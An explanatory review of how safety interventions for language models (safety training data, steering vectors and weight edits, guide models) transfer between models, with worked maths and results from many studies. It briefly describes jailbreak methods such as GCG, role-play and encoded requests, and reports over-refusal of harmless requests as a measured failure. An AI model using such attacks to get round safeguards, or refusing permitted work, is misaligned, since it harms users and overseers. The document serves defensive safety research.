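# Training data, weight changes and guided decoding compared as portable ways to make language models safer

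## What are the three kinds of safety intervention, and what does portability mean?

A large language model is a program trained on very large collections of writing to continue text. Without further work, it may help with a harmful request as readily as with a harmless one. Developers can make it safer in three main ways. A *data-level intervention* chooses the examples the model trains on. A *weight-level intervention* changes the model's internal numbers directly, without an ordinary training run. A *decoding-time intervention* adjusts the probabilities of the next words, or chooses among possible continuations, while the model writes.

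New models appear every few months, and developers would rather not redo the safety work each time. *Portability* is how much of an intervention built for one model works on another, and how much developers must redo. Most of the evidence comes from models with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters that are open, meaning anyone can download their internals. The findings may not apply to the much larger commercial systems.

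### From a request to a reply

Suppose a user asks a chat model to write an email that tricks people into giving up their bank passwords. The chat software wraps the request in a template, which separates the user's message from the *system prompt*, a standing instruction from whoever runs the service. A *tokenizer* then cuts the text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers differ between model families, so "passwords" may be one token in one model and two in another.

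Inside the model every token becomes a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B, a widely studied open model from Meta. The list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, a small feed-forward network transforms the result, and both add their output to the running list. These lists are the model's *activations*. The *weights* are the stored numbers that the layers use to compute them: weights stay the same from one request to the next, while activations depend on the request. After the last layer the model converts the final token's list into *logits*, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write the whole path as a chain of functions,

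$$M(p) = \text{Unembed} \circ \phi^{(\ell)} \circ \cdots \circ \phi^{(1)} \circ \text{Embed}(p),$$

where $p$ is the prompt and each $\phi$ is one layer.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the chain again. The opening matters a lot for a request like this one, because a reply that begins "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse. If the only possible openings were "Subject", with a logit of 3, and "Sorry", with a logit of 2, softmax would give them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Adding 2 to the logit for "Sorry" would swap the two probabilities.

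Data-level interventions try to produce that reversal before the request arrives. *Training* runs the model on example text, measures how much probability it gave the correct next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, in this case perhaps harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRA as freezing a weight matrix $W$ and training only an addition to it, $\Delta W = BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8 (the shorter dimension of $B$ and $A$), LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

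Weight-level interventions act inside the layers. They may use a *steering vector*, a fixed direction that shifts the activations; a *weight edit*, a calculated change to selected weights; or a *weight difference*, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. Decoding-time interventions act after the layers, on the logits. They often use a *guide model*, a second model whose predictions or scores adjust the next-token choices of the *target model*, the model being made safer.

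The three kinds overlap a little. A LoRA adapter changes a model's weights, but it comes from training on examples, so it counts as data-level when developers retrain it for each model. If they instead insert the finished adapter into a different model, it counts as weight-level because they are transferring a weight difference. Guide models have often had safety fine-tuning themselves, but they count as decoding-time interventions because the target model's weights don't change.

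### Why a steering vector counts as a weight change

Steering software usually adds its vector while the model runs, so many authors classify steering as an inference-time method. Skifstad and colleagues list it alongside prompt engineering and guided decoding. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, group it with methods that use an expert model to modify output probabilities. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, put it in its own family because it changes activations, whereas fine-tuning changes weights and prompting changes the input.

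The arithmetic supports a different grouping. A linear step in a layer multiplies the incoming activations $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed list of numbers $b$, the *bias*. Steering adds a vector $v$ with strength $m$ to the result:

$$Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with a different bias, so Xu and colleagues treat steering as a parameter update that changes only $b$. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early practical use of this equivalence, adds one constant vector per layer to make models more truthful. Its developers showed how to write that vector into a bias term and released an edited Llama 2 7B as a stand-alone model.

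This works only if the layer has a bias term and the vector applies the same shift at every token. Llama models have no bias terms at the relevant places unless someone adds them. The need for a bias explains an apparent contradiction with Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), who write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that weights can absorb a projection (an operation that removes a direction from the activations) but not a constant offset. That is correct for the matrix $W$, whose contribution varies with $h$, but a bias can hold the offset. No stored bias can reproduce the controller that Skifstad and colleagues built, because it measures the current activation at each layer and scales its push to fit.

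A steering vector's portability depends more on what the vector consists of than on when the software adds it. A steering vector and a weight edit are both numbers in one model's internal coordinates, and both can lose their meaning in a model that arranges its coordinates differently. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that work on a model's internal representations, also covers activation steering and weight editing together. Ostermann and colleagues fairly object that an operator can switch a vector off at once, while fine-tuning is hard to reverse. That difference matters a good deal for running a service but little for moving the vector to another model.

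### What it takes to move an intervention

An intervention's portability depends on what is moved from one model to the other, what the two models must have in common, and what the developer has to redo. The three kinds of intervention differ in all of these respects, and in the access they require.

| | Data-level | Weight-level | Decoding-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object that moves | Text | Vector, weight edit or weight difference | Guide model |
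| What must match | Very little | Dimensions, layer layout, internal directions | Usually the tokenizer |
| What to redo or retune | The training run | Layer and strength, often the vector itself | Strength of guidance |
| Access needed | Training access | Read and write access to internals | Logits at every step |

A dataset can be copied exactly, but copying it saves only the work of writing it. Shen and colleagues point out that safety training typically requires fine-tuning each target model or checkpoint (a saved version of a model) separately. Their method trains only a small guide model. One guide with 1.1 billion parameters worked with Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned relative of Llama 2. This was possible because the guide and these models share a tokenizer, so their lists of probabilities line up token by token. The team used different guides for targets from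 the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

Reusing a steering vector on another model is different from reusing the procedure that computes it, though the two are easy to confuse. If researchers recompute the vector for every model they test, their results can show only that the procedure transfers. Even the procedure may not work on every model. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested spectral editing of activations (SEA), which projects activations towards good examples and away from bad ones. SEA was effective only on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B; the same settings failed on Llama 3 8B.

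Portability also depends on how closely the two models are related, and the effect differs for each kind of intervention. A minor update may keep the tokenizer, the dimensions and most of the weights, while a new generation may keep much less. Llama 3 8B has the same width and number of layers as Llama 2 7B, but Meta trained it from scratch with a new tokenizer. An old steering vector therefore fits the new model in size, but its direction may no longer mean anything. Llama 2 13B shares its tokenizer with the 7B model, so a guide carries over easily, but the 13B model's activations are 5,120 numbers wide, so a vector of 4,096 does not fit without conversion. Between unrelated families, such as Llama and Qwen, the tokenizer, the dimensions and the training can all differ. Text can still be reused as is, but a vector needs a learned translation between the two activation spaces, and a guide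 needs a way around the mismatch in tokens.

### Access, and the system prompt as a baseline

Access to the model often determines which interventions are possible, regardless of their portability. Data-level work requires the weights and the hardware to train them, or a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service. Weight-level work requires permission to read and change the model's internals, which in practice means an open model. Si and colleagues restrict output-level methods to open models as well, because those methods need the logits. Methods that generate several complete replies and keep the safest are an exception, because they need only the text and a way to score it.

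A system prompt requires none of this. Anyone who can send text to a model can tell it to refuse harmful requests, and the same paragraph works as input to any chat model, open or closed. A system prompt is therefore the natural baseline, since an intervention that requires more access should do better than a few sentences of instructions. The baseline is fairly strong. When Si and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the default safety prompt from Llama 2, its refusals of harmful requests rose from 67.5% to 90%, and the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request, fell from 78% to 10%. But the same text can have a different effect on another model. On Llama 2 7B, the prompt raised refusals of *harmless* requests from 40% to 91%.

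### How researchers measure the result

Four measures recur in these studies. The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards that succeed. Studies define success differently. Si and colleagues count any reply that does not refuse, while Shen and colleagues use a judge model to rate how harmful the reply is. *Over-refusal* means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform, gives the example "how to kill a Python process", and many studies use XSTest, a collection of such prompts. *Utility* is performance on ordinary tasks. Common tests are MT-Bench, where a judge model grades open-ended answers from 1 to 10, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

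The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases. Si and colleagues' list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "harmful" and "I must", so a helpful answer that mentions a harmful side effect can count as a refusal. Keyword matching also misses politer or less direct refusals. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), Khan, Channawar and colleagues report that their keyword classifier caught only 57.5% of refusals. Matching on opening words is even harder with newer models. For example, Qwen 3 starts its reasoning with "Okay," whether or not it is about to refuse, according to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026).

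Incoherent output causes a worse error. Strong steering can reduce a model to repetition or nonsense, which phrase matching counts as compliance because it contains no apology. This probably happened to Llama 3 8B when Si and colleagues tested a variant of SEA aimed at reducing bias. The model's MT-Bench score dropped from 7.5 to 1.01, almost the lowest possible, so it was hardly producing usable answers. Its safety scores made it look dangerous, because refusals of harmful requests fell from 90.5% to 7% and GCG's success rate reached 99%. The fall in over-refusal from 5% to 1% looked like an improvement. MMLU rose slightly, from 45.4% to 46.5%, so a multiple-choice test alone is not enough to establish that a model still works.

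The direction of the error depends on the experiment. Gibberish makes a safety method look worse than it is and exaggerates the success of an attack that tries to remove refusals. If a judge checks only whether the reply gives harmful help, the bias can reverse, because gibberish gives no such help and the judge scores a broken model as safe.

Some researchers now check coherence separately. Khan and colleagues discard replies of fewer than five tokens, replies that repeat a token more than 15 times in a row, and replies that the unsteered model finds extremely improbable; at one layer this removed about 24% of the data. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, count steering as successful only if the behaviour changes and the reply stays coherent. With a better judge, few incoherent replies may be counted as successes. In a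 human check for *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), both raters found that 4 of 67 replies the judge model had marked as successful attacks were incoherent.

Judges still disagree about readable text. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 replies to GCG attacks, half from a Llama 2 model and half from a Llama 3 model. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. One evaluator rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable and another rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable, while human labels showed little difference. Small gaps between rates from different studies therefore carry little information, and comparisons are safest within a single study that scored every method the same way.

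## Can a safety dataset be reused on another model?

When researchers trained several models on the same safety dataset, nearly all the models became safer. The improvement varied a lot depending on how the researchers ran the training and who wrote the replies. Almost all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning. Developers can also filter harmful text out of the pretraining data, but only if they train the model from scratch.

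### How training on safety examples works

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good replies. Training tries to reduce a number called the *loss*, which Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the reply, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before that token, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The loss is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens of the good reply.

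For the phishing request in the previous section, the model gave "Sorry" a probability of 27% and "Subject" 73%. The training example pairs that request with "Sorry, I can't help with that." The first token adds −ln 0.27, or 1.31, to the loss. For each logit, the slope of the loss is the model's probability for that token, minus 1 if the token is the correct one, so the slope is −0.73 for "Sorry" and +0.73 for "Subject". Subtracting each slope from its logit would lower the loss by raising "Sorry" from 2 to 2.73 and reducing "Subject" from 3 to 2.27, which would give "Sorry" a probability of 61%. Real training adjusts the weights rather than the logits, in much smaller steps, and combines the slopes for every token of many replies. The model uses the same weights for other requests, so a few hundred examples can also change its replies to requests that aren't in the dataset, including some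 harmless ones.

*Preference optimisation* also uses bad replies. Each example has a request $x$, a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$. The usual method had been to train a separate reward model that scores replies, and then to apply reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both steps with a single loss function, known as DPO. For one example, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, give it as

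$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ scales the comparison.

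Suppose the chosen reply is a refusal and the rejected reply is a finished phishing email. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. After some training, the log-probability of the refusal has risen by 2 and that of the email has fallen by 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bracket equals 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it would be the same if the log-probability of the refusal had fallen by 1 and that of the email by 6. Any feature that separates chosen replies from rejected ones can widen the gap, even if it has nothing to do with safety.

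A related method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss with a term that compares chosen and rejected replies, and it needs no frozen copy of the model.

### What developers have to redo

The requests, replies and preference labels carry over unchanged, but several settings of the training run depend on the target model.

Reusing a safety dataset on another model can require changing the chat format. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) put its safety examples into each model family's own template. The Qwen2.5 template opens with a system prompt that introduces the model as Qwen, while the paper's Llama 3 template has no system prompt. The number of training *epochs* (passes through the data) also differed slightly, with three for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and four for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Steering these three models with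 a refusal vector took larger adjustments, with strengths from 0.1 to 3.0 needed to reach comparable safety.

Reasoning models need a bigger change to the dataset, because they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer and most older safety datasets contain only answers. *PsychoSafe* (2026) adapted human-written refusals to train Qwen 3.5 27B. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, was given each request and its existing refusal, and wrote a reconstructed reasoning trace to go between them. The 7,019 training pairs then had the format that Qwen normally produces.

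Developers also have to choose how long to train and how much ordinary data to mix in, since a model trained only on refusals may start to refuse too much. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) reused a published set of 1,000 safety examples, added its harmless companion examples for a total of about 2,000, and doubled the number of epochs. More training does not always make a model safer. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), where a fine-tuned teacher model supervises a student, training the teacher for five epochs instead of two reduced the safety score on one test from 78% to 56%.

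### The same examples in several models

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of reuse in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They knew of no open dataset for safety fine-tuning, so they made one. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, turned them into instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, mostly refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA. They found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the mix, made the models substantially safer, with very similar results in all three.

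Later work repeated this with reasoning models. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with 41,000 harmful requests from 18 sources. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, answered each one with the relevant safety policy in its prompt. GPT-4o then graded the answers on safety, use of the policy and quality of reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the team cut these to a varied set of 1,000. They trained five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on this set with the same default settings. Averaged over four tests, the models' share of safe replies ranged from 36% to 68% before training and from 90% to 96% afterwards. The smallest model gained most. Changes in average scores on reasoning tests ranged from −3.0 to +1.3 points.

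The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Wang, Tu and colleagues also trained the 1.5B and 7B models on SafeChain, an earlier dataset of safety reasoning. When they used all 40,000 examples, about 71% of replies were safe. When they used a random 1,000, the figures were 66% and 67%, so forty times as much data added only about four percentage points.

These five models were a favourable case for STAR-1, however, because DeepSeek had made all of them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on output from DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the STAR-1 replies. The result also depended heavily on the training method. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5B model on the same STAR-1 data and reduced harmful replies on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, only from 82% to 77%. Wang, Tu and colleagues had reduced them from 82% to 7%. For the 7B model, harmful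 replies fell from 64% to 1% in the original study and from 64% to 48% in the repeat. Both teams used a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the replies.

The most likely explanation is that Wang, Tu and colleagues updated every weight, while Lee and colleagues applied LoRA to only two kinds of matrix in each layer. The batch sizes also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA. The repeat worked much better on the 8B model, where harmful replies fell from 54% to 4%. A developer who copies a dataset but not the training setup may therefore get a much smaller safety gain than the published figures suggest, particularly with a small model.

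In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) varied both the model and the loss function. They started with three *base models*, which have had pretraining but no chat or safety training. The first version used SFT on 16,000 harmless requests from Alpaca and 4,000 requests from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. A second version added chains of reasoning to the replies, and a third used ORPO. The table gives the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, which in this study includes both direct and disguised requests.

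| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |

All nine trained models were safer than the base models, but after plain SFT, attacks succeeded more than four times as often on Llama and Gemma as on Qwen. For Llama and Gemma, the training method made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Reasoning helped less on WildJailbreak, a collection of more elaborate attacks, where success rates were 35% to 48% after plain SFT and 37% to 45% with reasoning. ORPO lowered them to between 3% and 22%.

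The loss function may not fully explain ORPO's results. ORPO requires rejected replies, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate training set for it, with 11,179 prompts matched to BeaverTails. The ORPO models were probably trained on far more safety examples than the others. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared six training objectives on the same data, but they used ordinary tasks such as mathematics, to measure how much safety the models lost. Results clustered by model family after 25,000 tokens of training and began to cluster by objective at 400,000. If safety data works the same way, the loss function matters little in a short run and more in a long one.

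The same examples also left the models with different weak points. After plain SFT, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar framings. Qwen3 resisted those better but was more easily fooled by encoded requests, such as text with its letters shifted along the alphabet. Nguyen and colleagues connect this to differences inside the models, though the link is a correlation across three models. A single attention head had the largest effect on refusal in the SFT version of Llama, while feed-forward networks had the largest effect in Qwen3. Because the weak points differ, developers have to repeat the safety evaluation for each model, with several kinds of attack, even when the data is identical.

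### Do models learn better from their own replies?

A refusal written by another model also has that model's phrasing, length, formatting and style of reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of every token in the reply, so the target model learns these traits along with the refusal and may lose some of its own skills.

A dataset's format alone can make a large difference. Wang, Tu and colleagues removed the reasoning from their STAR-1 examples and trained on the answers only. In the 1.5B reasoning model, the share of safe replies fell from 90% to 54%. Ordinary chat models did better without the reasoning, with the share rising from 91% to 98% in Llama 3.1 8B. A dataset made for one kind of model may therefore need editing to suit the other.

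Lee and colleagues describe the mismatch mathematically with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the target model before safety training, and let a filter accept only safe replies. If $r$ is the distribution of the accepted replies in a dataset, then

$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \alpha + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}^{+}),$$

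where $\alpha$ is the share of the target model's own replies that the filter accepts and $p_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ is the distribution of those accepted replies. If the filter accepts 20% of them, the first term is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, whoever wrote the dataset. The second term is zero only if the dataset matches the target model's own safe replies. Another author adds to the divergence, so the model has to change more than safety requires. As the team acknowledges, a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee a better model.

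ThinkSafe generates the training data from the target model. A model that usually complies with harmful requests produces few safe replies to learn from, so ThinkSafe adds an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. Llama Guard then filters the replies, and the model trains on the accepted ones with the instruction removed. For harmless requests, the training data uses the model's normal replies.

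The instruction is essential. When the researchers left it out, they sampled five replies per request and kept the request only if all five were safe. A request that gets a safe reply half the time passes that test only 3% of the time. The remaining requests were therefore mostly ones the model already handled well, and Qwen3 8B got no safer.

With the instruction, harmful replies from Qwen3 4B on HarmBench, a standard test, fell from 38% to 10%, and the model's average reasoning score rose from 74% to 77%. Across seven models from two families, ThinkSafe had the best overall safety score on six. This score averages three rates of harmful replies and one of over-refusal, so lower is better. On the seventh, the 8B DeepSeek model, STAR-1 data scored 13.6 and ThinkSafe 19.1, but the model's reasoning score was three points lower with STAR-1 than with ThinkSafe.

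Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether it matters which model writes the safety data. They had two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and the 1.5B DeepSeek model, write safety data with the same instruction, then trained each model on the other's replies. The DeepSeek model's safety score rose by 14.3 points with Qwen's data, compared with 8.0 points with its own. But training on the other model's replies lowered both models' reasoning scores, Qwen's by 22.6 points. Another model's replies can therefore improve safety more than a model's own, and the advantage of self-written data is mainly that the model keeps its other abilities.

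In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the same student model reached different levels of safety with different teachers, but the teacher's size did not predict how safe the student became. Smaller teachers did cause larger losses of utility.

Preference data has another problem, because the two replies in a pair can come from different sources. Wang, Chen and colleagues used the same 10,000 requests to build several DPO datasets and trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each. GPT-4o judged the replies to 100 harmful requests. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the six models.

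| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's best | Target model's worst | 1–29% |
| Alpaca-based models, human choice | Alpaca-based models, human choice | 4–41% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 4–39% |
| GPT-4o | Target model | 30–66% |
| Larger open model | Target model | 33–69% |

Replies from GPT-4o gave some of the worst results, although they should have been good examples. The training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell the chosen replies from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. The models had apparently learned to recognise GPT-4o's style, which is enough to widen the gap in the DPO formula. Obvious differences in style don't explain the poor results. When the team evened out length, formatting or relevance in a similar dataset, the attack success rate was between 49% and 60%,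 compared with 51% before.

The second row suggests that mixing authors within a pair is a bigger problem than using unfamiliar authors. Those pairs came from a published dataset, and none of the target models had written them. Training on them still made every model 25 to 31 points safer than training on the GPT-4o pairs did. Self-written pairs added another 3 to 22 points. An existing preference dataset can therefore work fairly well on a new model, provided that similar models wrote both replies in each pair. The ranking depends partly on how safety is measured, though. When Wang, Chen and colleagues counted refusal phrases instead of using the judge, pairs from the pool of 11 models did at least as well as self-written pairs in all six cases.

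Self-written data doesn't remove the mismatch entirely, because the model changes during training while the dataset still reflects the model as it was at the start. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a model trained on its own safe replies still differed substantially from the same model with a safety prompt. The alternative is to generate new replies throughout training. Lee and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 0.6B and got a slightly better safety score than with a fixed dataset (28.9 against 29.7, where lower is better) and a reasoning score 1.7 points higher, but it took about twelve times as long.

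When each target model writes its own training replies, developers reuse the list of requests and the procedure, but not the replies. This works only if the model already has some idea of what a safe reply looks like. Lee and colleagues warn that a base model without safety training may not, and in that case borrowed replies are still the obvious starting point.

### Turning steering and guidance into training data

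Developers can also use text to transfer the effect of a weight-level or decoding-time intervention to another model. They apply the steering vector or the guide model to a source model, collect its replies and discard the bad ones. Then they train the target model on the requests and remaining replies alone. Because only text passes between the two models, their internals don't need to match. However, developers must pay for a training run, and the target model may also learn the source model's other behaviors.

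Some of the methods above already work this way. Wang, Chen and colleagues used a decoding-time method to produce DPO pairs, having a reward model pick the best and worst of several replies. The trained model no longer needs the reward model. ThinkSafe does something similar with a prompt, which its developers call "refusal steering" although it involves no steering vector. The version of ThinkSafe that generates new replies throughout training resembles a guide model more closely. A copy of the model with the refusal instruction supplies probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the target model towards them. Like most guide models, this version needs matching tokenizers.

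In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors to generate training data for safety detectors rather than for safer chat models. A detector needs examples of bad output, which well-behaved models seldom produce, so the researchers steered OLMo 2 7B *towards* four faults: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness to a source document. They computed the vector for each fault from 128 contrasting pairs. They then replaced the real bad examples in a training set with the steered replies, trained Mistral 7B on that set to recognise the fault, and tested it on real, unsteered text. For comparison, they made another training set by prompting for bad replies.

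With the best settings, steered data produced a better detector than prompted data for three of the four faults, all but toxicity. But only 41 of 136 settings beat prompting. Stronger steering usually produced the fault more reliably, but it also made the replies less coherent and more alike, so the detector had less varied examples to learn from. Moderate strengths tended to work best. Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing the strength with a combined score for success, coherence and diversity, which predicted the detector's performance more consistently than success and coherence alone.

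To make a chat model safer in the same way, developers would steer the source model towards safe replies and fine-tune the target model on them. They would also need to check that the replies vary, since a model trained on near-identical refusals may learn little more than a stock phrase.

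## Can a steering vector or a weight edit be moved to another model?

Researchers have made larger models safer with steering vectors taken from smaller models in the same family. They usually had to convert the vector to fit the larger model, then choose a new layer and strength. Weight differences are simpler to move between close versions of a model, where adding the old difference to the new weights can be enough. However, the main tests of this method measured general ability rather than safety.

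### Building a vector, an edit and a difference

To build a steering vector, researchers usually run a model on two sets of prompts, $D_+$ and $D_-$, that differ in one behaviour. They record the activations $h$ at the last token of each prompt, at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which tests whether small models can steer large ones, builds its vectors this way:

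$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x).$$

Steering at that layer turns each activation $h$ into $h + \alpha v$, and a negative strength $\alpha$ pushes away from the behaviour.

Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per activation. Two refused requests give (3, 4) and (5, 6), with a mean of (4, 5). Two answered requests give (0, 2) and (2, 0), with a mean of (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (3, 4). If a new request gives (2, 1), adding half the steering vector ($\alpha = 0.5$) moves it to (3.5, 3), much closer to the refused requests.

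A *projection edit* removes a direction instead of adding one, and it does so in the weights. Let the columns of $V$ be directions that carry an unwanted behaviour, each of length 1 and all at right angles. The edit replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$PW, \qquad P = I - VV^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. $V^\top$ measures how much of each direction the layer's output contains, and $V$ subtracts that amount. ProFS, a method for reducing toxic output, uses an edit of this form. If the unwanted direction is (0.8, −0.6) and the layer produces (3.5, 3), the output contains 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.6 × 3 = 1 unit of it. Subtracting that unit leaves (2.7, 3.6), which contains none.

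A weight difference needs no activations at all. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, write the weights of an old base model as $m_s$ and those of its fine-tuned version as $m_s'$. They add the difference to a new base model, $m_t$:

$$\Delta_s = m_s' - m_s, \qquad m_t' \approx m_t + \Delta_s.$$

If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and the same weight is 0.48 in the new base model, the transfer sets it to 0.51. The method assumes that fine-tuning the new model would have changed its weights in roughly the same way.

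### Why a plain copy usually fails

A vector or a weight matrix doesn't fit a model of a different width, and even at the same width its numbers can lose their meaning. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, explain this loss of meaning with a symmetry of neural networks. Anyone can reorder the units in one layer, as long as they reorder the next layer's weights to match:

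$$W_1' = \Pi W_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 \Pi^\top.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the reordering and $\Pi^\top$ undoes it, so the network's final output stays the same. Training doesn't favour any particular order, so two separate runs can produce models that behave the same way but order their coordinates differently.

Suppose a second toy model has the same width as the first but represents refusal along (−4, 3). Copying the first model's vector, (3, 4), pushes at a right angle to that direction, because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. This doesn't affect refusal and may disturb something else. Such misses are normal in real models, because two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

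The same layer can also do different things in different models. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida et al., 2026) looked for the layer whose activations best predicted unsafe behaviour in several models. Counting from zero, it was layer 26 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 78 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. In the Ministral 3 family, it was layer 21 of 34 in the 8B model and layer 20 of 40 in the 14B model. Keeping the same layer number when moving between sizes would therefore have been a poor choice for Llama, and keeping the same relative depth would have missed the best layer in both families.

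In at least one exceptional case, safety vectors worked in another model without translation. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) introduces rank-one safety injection (ROSI), a weight edit that builds a model's own safety vector into its weights to strengthen the model's safety. Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B happen to have the same width, so the paper also inserts each model's vector directly into the other. Both models became safer with little loss of utility, and the 14B model gained more from the 32B model's vector than from its own.

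That is surprising if the two models have unrelated coordinates. They may share more structure than separate training would suggest, but the experiment compared only the two real vectors, without a random vector as a control. Steering in a random direction can sometimes reduce harmful behaviour too. When Bonás and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along three random directions, unsafe actions fell by 10 to 15 percentage points in one of their two prompt settings, with almost no change in ordinary tool use.

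### Learning a translation from harmless prompts

The usual remedy is to run both models on the same prompts and learn how their activations correspond. Researchers look for a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ that predict model B's activations from model A's with the smallest squared error:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b.$$

In the toy case, suppose one harmless prompt gives (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second, while another gives (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The matrix that fits both pairs is

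$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with no offset. It turns the old steering vector (3, 4) into (−4, 3), which is the second model's refusal direction, although neither prompt had anything to do with refusal.

The offset should not go into the translated vector. Steering model A changes its activation from $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, and the map turns that change into

$$\big(M(h + \alpha v) + b\big) - \big(Mh + b\big) = \alpha M v.$$

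The two copies of $b$ cancel, so Bonás and colleagues drop the offset. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* instead adds it to every translated vector, which shifts them all in the same direction, whatever behaviour each is meant to control.

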